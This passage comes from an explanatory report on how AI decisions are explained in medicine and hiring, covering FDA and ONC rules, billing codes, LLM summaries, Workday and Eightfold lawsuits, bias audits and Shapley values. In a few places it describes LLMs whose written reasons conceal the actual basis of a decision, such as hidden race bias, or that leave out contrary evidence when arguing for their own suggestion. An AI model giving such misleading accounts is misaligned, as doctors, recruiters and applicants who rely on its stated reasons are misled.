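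The FDA's other concern is automation bias, which the EU's AI Act also addresses. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The FDA expects this bias to grow under time pressure, because people have less time to consider other information. An explanation can counteract the bias only if the doctor has time to read it.

Lawyers have criticised this part of the guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice. The FDA's evidence is thin, but the exclusion doesn't depend entirely on automation bias. A doctor with one minute to decide can't read a study report, even if she has no tendency to trust computers.

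A better objection is that the FDA draws the line by how urgent the decision is, not by how much time the doctor has. A family doctor with ten minutes per patient may not review the basis for a routine suggestion either. Covington adds that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The January revision moved the exclusion from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review, but the practical outcome stayed the same.

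### A suggestion to change a blood pressure drug

Suppose a family practice uses software that reads clinical notes and suggests changes to the treatment of high blood pressure. A 61-year-old man takes lisinopril, which causes a dry cough in some people. His latest note mentions a dry cough, and the software suggests that the doctor consider losartan, a drug from a different class that is less likely to cause one.

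The decision can wait a few days, so the software could qualify. The details below are invented.

| What the FDA recommends | What the doctor sees on the screen or one click away |
|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Supports family doctors in non-urgent treatment of adults with high blood pressure; not for use in pregnancy |
| Inputs | Typed notes from the past 12 months, medication list, blood pressure, kidney function and potassium; scanned letters are not included |
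| Development and validation | An LLM extracts symptoms and dates, and fixed rules from a named and dated guideline select the options. Tested on 2,000 notes from four clinics, with few patients over 80; missed 7% of recorded side effects |
| This patient | "Dry cough since January" (note of 3 March); lisinopril started on 10 February; the guideline passage on cough; two alternative drugs; no potassium result in the past year |

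The last row lets the doctor find a mistake. The cough began in January and the patient didn't start lisinopril until February, so the drug is probably not the original cause. The software matched the symptom to the side effect without comparing the dates. A display that highlighted only "dry cough" and "lisinopril" would have made the suggestion look convincing.

The missing potassium result matters too, because losartan can raise potassium. If the screen omitted the value, the doctor might assume the software had checked it. Because the screen shows that the result is missing, she can order the test before changing anything.

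The FDA also wants the display to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. The patient's details and the guideline passage belong beside the suggestion, while the validation results can go behind a link. The doctor probably needs to read those only before she starts using the software and after a major update. The developer may need to test whether doctors can use the display to review a suggestion.

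In this design, the rules that choose the drug are also the explanation. A developer could instead let an LLM read the note and recommend losartan directly, along with a guideline passage and quotations from the record. The doctor could still judge the recommendation on its merits, even if the LLM had made it for other reasons. That puts the doctor in a better position than a refused borrower, who needs to know what the lender's model actually used.

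The quotations may be one-sided. For example, another note might record that the patient stopped taking losartan two years ago because it made him dizzy. An LLM arguing for its own suggestion may leave this out even though every quotation it gives is accurate. The screen should therefore also show evidence against the suggestion, which the developer could find by separately searching the record for earlier reactions and contraindications. A deletion test like the home insurer's would show whether the recommendation was based on the cough.

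### Billing codes and the passages behind them

Explanations can be much shorter in medical coding, where software assigns diagnosis codes for billing rather than recommending treatment. The person checking a code mainly wants to know where the record supports it, and an insurer auditing the bill will ask the same thing. The natural explanation is the supporting passage, which a coder can usually check in seconds.

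Researchers have tried for years to find such passages automatically. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that picks out a few words of a discharge summary for each code. A physician judged the extracts for 100 codes and rated 22 of the network's as highly informative, compared with 13 from an older type of network. But a method that simply looked for words similar to the code's official description produced 20 highly informative extracts.

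That method did not use information about how the model chose the code, so its extracts could be faithful to the model only by coincidence. The physician still found them nearly as useful. This is reasonable for billing, because the hospital has to show that the record supports the code, whatever the software relied on. But a developer who wants to know why the software keeps assigning a wrong code would learn little from them.

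To measure progress, researchers need records in which people have marked the evidence. For *MDACE* (2023), Cheng, Jafari and colleagues had professional coders mark 3,934 passages in 302 inpatient charts, or about 13 per chart. Such marking is expensive, and few hospitals could do it for every type of record. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Maistro and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no such markings for training, yet finds evidence about as well as one trained on the coders' markings. It makes the coding model more robust to small changes in its input and combines two ways of attributing the model's output.

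An explanation sometimes needs more than one passage. Code I11.0, for example, requires evidence of both high blood pressure and heart failure, which may be pages apart. American coding rules treat the two as connected unless the record shows otherwise. A complete explanation would show both passages and the rule. If the screen showed only "heart failure", a coder couldn't tell whether I11.0 was right or whether the software had assigned it without evidence of high blood pressure.

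Supporting passages also can't help with a code that the software failed to assign, because there is no code on the screen to click on. Coders who check only the suggested codes will catch unsupported ones but miss conditions the software overlooked. A hospital can estimate how often this happens by having someone code a random sample of charts without seeing the suggestions.

### Summaries with links to the record

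Doctors increasingly get LLM summaries of patient records that they have no time to read in full. If each statement in a summary links to the entry it came from, the doctor can check the ones that matter to her decision. She might find, for example, that the entry behind "allergic to penicillin" was about the patient's mother.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) measures how often LLM-written clinical notes contain errors. Clinicians compared 12,999 sentences in generated notes with transcripts of the consultations and found that 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. They also found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) should have been included in the notes but were left out. They considered 84 of the unsupported sentences and 286 of the omissions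 to be major errors.

Links can help a doctor catch the 84 major errors in what the summaries state, but not the 286 major omissions. This is a serious limitation, since omissions are the more common major error. The rates depend on the model and the prompt, and changing the prompt lowered them considerably, so newer systems may do much better. But a link can only lead from a statement in the summary back to the record. To find an omission, somebody has to start from the record, for instance with a fixed list of items such as allergies, blood thinners and pending test results that every summary must either report or mark as not found.

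Checking every link would also use up time the summary is meant to save. At 15 seconds each, 40 statements would take ten minutes. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this work. It splits a generated text into simple statements, retrieves the related entries from the patient's record, and has an LLM judge whether the entries support each statement. Its judgements agreed with the clinicians' final verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%.

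The figure for the clinicians is just as important. If two of them disagree on more than one statement in ten, a link alone can't always settle whether the record supports a statement. For example, a note might mention "possible pneumonia", which becomes "treated for pneumonia" in the summary because the patient received antibiotics. Doctors would disagree about whether the record supports that. Software like this is probably most useful for directing a doctor to the doubtful statements, so that she opens five links instead of 40.

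A correct link proves only that the statement is in the record. Doctors often copy text from earlier notes, so a mistaken diagnosis can reappear for years. The link should therefore show who wrote the entry and when, and preferably whether it was new or copied.

### What clinicians say they want

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues asked ten clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine about explanations of model predictions (*What Clinicians Want*, 2019). The clinicians wanted to know which patient features had led to a prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement. They did not expect perfect accuracy, but they wanted to know when the model was likely to be wrong and to understand the cases in which it did badly. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

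This matches the FDA's list quite closely, particularly on missing information and untested groups of patients. But ten people are too few to establish what clinicians in general want. Clinicians in both specialties also make many decisions that the FDA would call time-critical, so these ten often work with software that can't qualify for the exemption, even if it meets every need they described.

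A larger study, *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (2023), found that developers tend to misjudge what clinicians want. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues followed 112 developers and clinicians who worked on decision support for intensive care. The developers wanted people to understand the model and relied on the data to establish what was true, while the clinicians wanted to know whether an output made clinical sense and relied on the patient. An explanation that a developer finds complete may therefore leave the doctor's question unanswered, as with the ranking of 200 features in Hong and colleagues' intensive care example.

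One risk of the clinicians' approach is that a doctor who asks only whether an explanation is plausible will tend to accept one that agrees with her first impression. The software is most valuable when that impression is wrong. In the blood pressure example, a doctor who already suspected lisinopril might glance at "dry cough" and approve the change. The dates help because they can reveal her mistakes as well as the software's. Interviews can't show whether explanations improve doctors' decisions, so that has to be tested in trials.

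Both studies also dealt mainly with predictions from measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. A doctor using a text system may simply want to see the original sentence.

### The end of the federal model card

Some of the information that clinicians and the FDA ask for has been available in American health record software since January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals rely on the certification to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Certified software with a predictive tool had to offer users a set of 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded the tool, its intended use and known risks, its training data, and how its developer validated and monitored it.

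The duty also covered text systems. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* lists natural language processing among the techniques, and says LLMs would probably count if the developer of the certified software supplied them for decisions. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the information had to be in plain language and available to users by direct display, by drilling down or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) still encouraged clinicians to ask their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

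ONC has since abolished the requirement. Its new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, came out in late October and ends the model card provisions on 28 December 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also removes developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date. ONC had proposed to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule cut only 14, but it kept the proposal to remove model cards.

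Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC's main reason for the removal was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. ONC also argued that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software.

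Both sides are probably right about who read the cards. A doctor on a night shift has little use for a description of training data, but the committee that approves the software needs one and, after a bad outcome, a record of what the developer promised. The card was a global explanation for validators, but ONC judged it by how often people used it as a local explanation for doctors.

The FDA still recommends much of the same information for software that claims the exemption, including the intended patients, the development data and the validation results. A developer that drops the model card may therefore weaken the claim that its software is exempt from device regulation. But the FDA's guidance isn't binding, and no official reviews the information before such software goes on sale. Many tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review, and Nonalgorithmic describes the rule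 against discrimination as the only federal safeguard left for them.

Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, along with an update whenever the model changes. Small rural hospitals, like small employers, may lack the bargaining power to do this, and they are less likely to employ anyone who could test the software.

A hospital can also record how often its staff overrule the software and why, which is evidence that no model card contains. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which software helps decide whether Medicare will cover a treatment, shows how informative such records can be. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The vendors are paid partly from the savings on denied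 requests, so a reviewer has good reason to ask which coverage rule the software had marked as unmet, and which passage in the record was the basis for that.

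## Resume matching: showing that applicants were judged on the job's criteria

Employers buy resume-matching software so that recruiters don't have to check every application themselves. A recruiter with 340 applications for one job could check each score against the resume, much as a doctor can check a suggestion against the patient's record, but she reads only the resumes at the top of the list. Most of the other applicants get a standard rejection email without anyone opening their file, so an explanation in hiring often has to account for a decision that no person consciously made.

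### From the resume to the shortlist

An invented posting for a payroll administrator asks for five skills: running a monthly payroll, filing payroll taxes, handling pension contributions, reconciling accounts and using spreadsheets. One applicant, Ana, "did the wages for 220 staff" at a bakery chain from 2015 to 2021, then spent two years caring for a parent, and has worked through a temp agency since.

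The software first extracts skills from the job posting and the application. Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, sells a tool called Candidate Skills Match that does this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes Workday as saying that the tool extracts the skills in both texts, determines how far they match, and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as pending or impossible to score. In Ana's case, the software has to recognise "did the wages" as running a payroll, or it won't credit her with a skill she has. This probably happens more often to people who learned the work in a small firm or another country, because they use different words for their skills.

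Many systems then compare more than skills. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed against the vendor Eightfold, describes how the company's Match Score works, based on a post by one of its engineers. A language model first compares the texts of the job and the profile. The software then calculates named features, such as the overlap in skills, the fit between the job's title and the candidate's past and predicted future titles, and the candidate's similarity to people who have done the job well. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings with known outcomes, combines the features into a score from 0 to 5.

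A much simplified formula, with invented weights, shows what the blending can do:

score = 0.5 × skills + 0.3 × job titles + 0.2 × similarity to current staff

| Applicant | Skills | Job titles | Similarity to current staff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Ana has four of the five skills and Ben has three. But Ben went to the same college as most of the payroll team and has no gap in his career, so he ranks 20th and she ranks 21st. The recruiter opens only the first 20 resumes, so Ana's is not read. Without the last term, Ana would score 0.67 and Ben 0.57.

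The rank also depends on who else applied. In a month with fewer applicants, Ana's score of 0.75 might have ranked her fifth. A complete explanation of her rejection would therefore have to cover the other applicants as well as her own resume.

### Where the wrong factor gets in

A resume rarely states a person's race, age or health, but it contains plenty of clues.

| Detail | What a model can infer from it | Where it can affect the result |
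|---|---|---|
| Name | Sex, ethnic origin | Comparison of whole texts |
| Graduation year, length of work history | Age | Features based on dates or experience |
| Gap or medical leave | Illness, pregnancy, caring duties | Fit with a typical career |
| School, clubs, address | Race, religion, social class | Similarity to current staff |
| Vocabulary and layout | First language, help from a coach | Extraction of skills |

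When Workday objected in court that nobody could tell which applicants were over forty, the judge replied that graduation year or work experience could often serve as a proxy for age. A model trained on past hiring decisions can learn to use the same proxies without anyone intending it.

Deleting the names helps with only one row of the table, and an employer can't delete every row. Years of experience, for example, may be a real requirement for a payroll job even though they correlate with age. The employer needs to know whether a detail affected the score in a way that the job justifies, and somebody has to test the system to find out.

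Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested the comparison step. They combined over 500 real resumes with names associated with Black or white men and women, and had embedding models match them to over 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured the white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and the female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages measure how often there was a significant difference, not the size of any one applicant's advantage.

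LLMs that are instructed to write an assessment can behave quite differently. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open models resumes to assess for interview. A simple instruction not to discriminate, which earlier work had suggested was enough to remove bias, stopped working once they made the prompt realistic. They did this by adding details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. This is the opposite of Wilson and Caliskan's result on race and of most of their results on sex.

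The two studies used different kinds of model, so they don't contradict each other. But an employer can't look up the direction of the bias in the literature and correct for it. It has to test its own model with its own prompt, and repeat the test when either changes.

Karvonen and Marks also found that the models picked up race from cues as subtle as a college affiliation, and that their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. An LLM that rejects Ben might write that he lacks experience with payroll taxes. This is true, but the LLM would have accepted the same resume under another name. A recruiter couldn't tell from the stated reason that the name changed the decision, but running the resume again with a different name would reveal it. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by finding the directions in the models' internal numbers that correspond to race and gender and neutralising them.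 This brought the differences below 2.5% in every case.

### What the recruiter, the applicant and the employer need

The recruiter needs a reason to shortlist someone and may have to defend it to the hiring manager. For Ana, a useful display lists the five skills, shows the resume sentence that supports each one the software found, and marks the one it couldn't find. The recruiter can then see that the software counted "did the wages" as payroll, or correct it if it missed this.

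Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed candidates, recruiters and hiring managers for *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*. Recruiters preferred fuller written explanations, which gave them talking points to convince both sides of a match. Hiring managers preferred a graph that gave them an overview. Candidates wanted a short text that let them quickly judge whether a job suited them. Because the system recommends jobs, these candidates were deciding whether to pursue a vacancy. A rejected applicant has a different question and may care less about brevity.

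Explanations of the shortlist can't help the recruiter find a good applicant ranked 190th, just as explanations of the billing codes that software assigns can't help anyone find the codes it missed. She would have to open some of the low-ranked resumes. She could start with 20 chosen at random for each vacancy, which wouldn't take long.

A rejected applicant needs to know which requirement she failed, which text the employer relied on, and whether software or a person ruled her out. If the employer tells her "We found no evidence that you have filed payroll taxes," she can reply that this experience is on page two of her resume, or take a course. She can't do either if she is told only that "Other candidates more closely matched our needs," which is probably true of everyone who receives that message.

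The employer and the vendor need proof that they judged applicants on the job's criteria. In a disparate impact case about race, an employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The employer has to show where the criteria came from, such as a study of what payroll administrators do, and that the scores depend on those criteria. Explaining one score isn't enough to prove this. The employer would struggle to justify the last term in the formula above. I3, the only resume-matching developer among the Munich interviewees, wanted explanations for debugging, which comes closest to this need because a developer would look for the same faults.

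### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of these questions is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree. According to his complaint, he has applied unsuccessfully since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing at the same company. His resume lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men.

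Mobley claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. For those claims, he must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity, but he needn't prove intent. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they state a plausible claim.

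Workday mainly argued that the discrimination laws bind employers, whereas it sells software. But those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if its customers delegate a traditional function of employers to it, such as rejecting applicants. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone from historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know, so if the law didn't reach the vendor either, nobody would be liable. The CJEU closed a similar gap in SCHUFA.

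Under the agent theory, a software company isn't the employer's agent if its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. For example, the maker of a spreadsheet program isn't the agent of an employer who uses it to sort applicants by date of birth and drop everyone over forty. In 2025 the court applied this limit to Workday's platform. Applicants whom the software screened only by criteria that the employer alone had selected have no claim against Workday as the employer's agent.

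Suppose Ana applies for a job and the employer's filter rejects her because she doesn't have a payroll certificate. The software is carrying out the employer's rule, so any complaint about the rule concerns the employer. If Candidate Skills Match rates her "low" instead, the result comes from Workday's AI. She would get the same email either way, so she needs a record of which step eliminated her to know whom to hold responsible, even if she has no interest in how the model works.

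### What the plaintiffs still have to show

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. To belong, a person must be at least 40 and have applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person. The employer must have received that result, unless the software rejected the person automatically. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The judge replied that the group's size was no reason not to notify its members.

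She also noted that Workday can see which customers have switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. So at least some of the records exist, but applicants have no routine way to see them. The court later ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled AI features. HR Dive reports that Workday had tried to leave out applicants scored by HiredScore, another of its products.

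The case grew in June 2026, when the court allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the court also let one plaintiff argue that the tools use medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, as a proxy for disability.

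On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent wider classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't contain it. A hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

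No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far decide who can sue, on what legal theory, and in how large a group.

Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a good reason not to infer much from a rejection email, but it doesn't show that the features are neutral, because most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence anyway. A better test would compare how often applicants over and under forty reach an interview with the feature on and with it off. This would require obtaining or estimating the applicants' ages.

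The age claim could also fail on a point of law. According to HR Dive, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. Judge Lin had taken the opposite view in 2024.

Private lawsuits like this one have become more important because the federal government has withdrawn from this area. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, supported Mobley earlier in the case. The agency relied on guidance about hiring algorithms that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact.

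### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to see the score

Mobley's lawyers have to prove a pattern across many thousands of applications. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who sued Eightfold in January 2026, are asking for something an individual could use. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for jobs at PayPal, Microsoft and other companies that use Eightfold, and got no interviews. She and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's reports on applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), and they don't allege discrimination.

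If they are right, applicants would have stronger rights than refused borrowers under the same Act. A borrower gets a notice after the lender has decided. Before an employer obtains a report on an applicant, it must tell her in a separate document and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a chance to dispute it. The company that compiled the report must disclose its contents and sources on request and investigate anything she disputes.

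The main dispute is over where Eightfold gets its information about applicants. The plaintiffs allege that it supplements what applicants submit with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and with its own inferences about their attitudes and abilities. Eightfold has denied part of this, saying "we do not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after the case moved to federal court, Eightfold argued that it is a software company and neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports.

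In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that would have helped the plaintiffs, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025 together with the credit circulars. The guidance said that a company producing scores for employers could be covered by the Act if it uses data from public sources or from its other customers. Even under that reading, a tool that compares only Ana's resume with the posting might fall outside the Act. A victory for Kistler could therefore give rights only to applicants whom a vendor has researched beyond their resumes.

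It is also unclear how much the report would explain. With a copy, Ana might discover errors she could dispute, such as another woman's profile attached to hers, or her six years at the bakery chain recorded as six months. But she could hardly dispute a predicted future job title, because nobody knows what it will be. The FCRA gives people access to information about themselves, so a list of her data and a score of 2.5 might satisfy it without telling her how the data led to the score.

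### What a bias audit measures

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice, as Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The law does not require the employer to give rejected candidates a reason.

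The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Vendors use the same measure to compare products. Eightfold's researchers ran the comparison described at the start, and the purpose-built model they compared with LLMs was the company's own Match Score. On about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, they reported a lowest impact ratio by race of 0.957 for the Match Score and 0.809 or less for the LLMs. If these figures are accurate, the Match Score does well on this measure, but Kistler could not learn anything from them about her own applications.

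Impact ratios also depend on which applications the auditor counts together. Suppose an employer uses one tool to fill two kinds of job:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 400 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Office | 90 of 600 (15%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.33 |
| Both together | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.95 |

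The published ratio, which combines all types of job, could be 0.95 even if white applicants for office jobs were three times as likely to be selected as Black applicants. This could happen because a larger share of the Black applicants applied for warehouse jobs, where the tool selects a higher share of both groups. An auditor who reports each type of job separately would find the disparity, but small employers may have too few applicants for the separate ratios to be reliable.

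An impact ratio, like a lender's refusal rates, doesn't reveal individual mistakes. If the software overlooks "did the wages" equally often in every group, the ratio doesn't change, and only an explanation of Ana's score would reveal the error. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it wouldn't have tested two of Mobley's three claims.

Mills reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, and that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

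### Would reasons help applicants game the system?

Employers have a practical objection to giving detailed reasons. If a rejected applicant learns that her resume lacked "account reconciliation", she can add the phrase to the next one whether or not she has reconciled an account. An LLM can rewrite a whole resume to match a posting in seconds. The risk is greater for vendors, because a trick that works on one customer's ranking may work on the others. Workday, one such vendor, says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

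How serious this is depends on the criterion. If the reason is a missing licence, the applicant has to get one, and the employer gains a qualified candidate. If the reason is low similarity to current staff, she can only imitate them, for example by copying phrases from their online profiles. That would fool the software without making her any better at the job, so the criterion was already a poor one.

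Self-reported skills are the difficult case. Account reconciliation is a legitimate requirement for a payroll job, but it's easy to claim and the employer can't check it from the resume alone. If all 340 applicants list all five skills, the software can no longer use those skills to distinguish them, and the recruiter has to sort the applicants herself. The employer could ask for details that are harder to invent, such as how many people were on the payroll and which software the applicant used, and give shortlisted applicants a short practical test. Both take time, and an employer that hires hundreds of people a month may reasonably prefer to tell applicants less.

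A partial explanation is enough for Ana. She needs to know the criterion and the passage the software relied on, or that it found no such passage. She doesn't need the weights or the cut-off score, which would be more useful to someone trying to get past the system with the least effort. The insurer in Habiba and colleagues' interviews also had to choose how much to disclose when it suspected fraud.

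Withholding the reasons for a rejection doesn't prevent applicants from gaming the software. Some already pay coaches to guess what it scores highly, and those with a friend in the recruitment team can ask. Secrecy mainly disadvantages applicants who have neither a coach nor a friend there. An employer that expects detailed reasons to lead to more false claims could test this by sending such reasons to a random half of its rejected applicants and comparing how many in each half reapply claiming skills they can't demonstrate in the practical test.

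## Whether explanation methods supply what these sectors need

Rejected applicants, lenders writing notices and doctors reading suggestions all need to know which passages the software relied on. Most practitioners look for these passages with feature attribution. Of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, eight mentioned SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods, and 73% found their methods insufficient. Each of these methods measures a real but slightly different property of a model, which often isn't the one the lender, doctor or applicant wanted to know about.

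### Dividing a score among phrases

SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a payoff fairly among the players of a game. For a text model, the phrases are the players and the score is the payoff. Take an invented insurance claim with three phrases: A "late notice", B "water damage" and C "receipt attached". The model's rejection score depends on which of them the text contains:

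| Phrases | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The Shapley value of phrase *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of phrases, *v*(*S*) is the score of a text containing only the phrases in *S*, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in score when *i* joins the group. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the phrases in *S* come before *i*. So the Shapley value is the average effect of adding the phrase, over every order in which one could build up the text.

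"Late notice" adds 0.30 to the empty text, 0.40 to B, 0.30 to C and 0.40 to B and C together:

φ_A = ⅓ × 0.30 + ⅙ × 0.40 + ⅙ × 0.30 + ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.35

A simpler method is to remove one phrase at a time from the full text and see how far the score falls.

| Phrase | Shapley value | Fall in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A "late notice" | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| B "water damage" | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C "receipt attached" | −0.10 | −0.10 |
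| Sum | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The Shapley values sum to 0.40, which is the rise from 0.20 to 0.60. The other column sums to more because A and B together add 0.10 more than they do separately. Removing either phrase loses that whole 0.10, so the removal method counts it twice, while the Shapley values split it equally between the two phrases.

Both columns are correct, but they suit different purposes. Suppose the insurer flags every claim that scores at least 0.42. Without the water damage, the score would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and the insurer would no longer flag the claim. Subtracting B's Shapley value from 0.60 leaves 0.45, which wrongly suggests that the flag would stay. A claimant who asks what would have changed the result therefore needs the second column. A lender that has to rank its reasons might prefer the first, because the shares add up.

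The analyst also has to decide what it means for a phrase to be absent. She could delete "late notice" or replace it with "prompt notice", and the two choices would give different values, as different benchmarks do for a scorecard. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) replaced phrases with neutral ones and used FinBERT, a small language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence about strong earnings scored 0.94, against −0.04 for a neutral sentence about a financial statement, and "strong" received 0.95 of the difference. The paper also proves that if a word raises the score in every context, its Shapley value can't be negative. That is reassuring for a word like "strong" but less helpful for a clinical note, where the effect of "heart failure" should depend on whether "no" comes before it.

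### LIME and gradient methods

LIME makes many random versions of the text with some words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula that adds up one weight per word, counting versions close to the original most heavily. These weights are the explanation. If all eight versions of the insurance claim counted equally, LIME would also give 0.35, 0.15 and −0.10. Counting nearly complete versions more heavily moves the first two values towards 0.40 and 0.20. Two analysts who choose different settings can therefore get different explanations of the same score.

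Gradient methods calculate, without removing any words, how much the score would change if the numbers in a word's vector changed very slightly. They are fast because they use the same calculus that trains the model. Integrated gradients, a popular version, adds up these changes along a path from a blank text to the real one. Chen and Guo object that text isn't continuous, and indeed there is no word halfway between a blank and "hail". Gradient methods also need access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank or hospital that rents a closed LLM doesn't have.

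### When the methods disagree

In the insurance example the methods at least agree on the order of the phrases, but in practice they often don't. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. 22 of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

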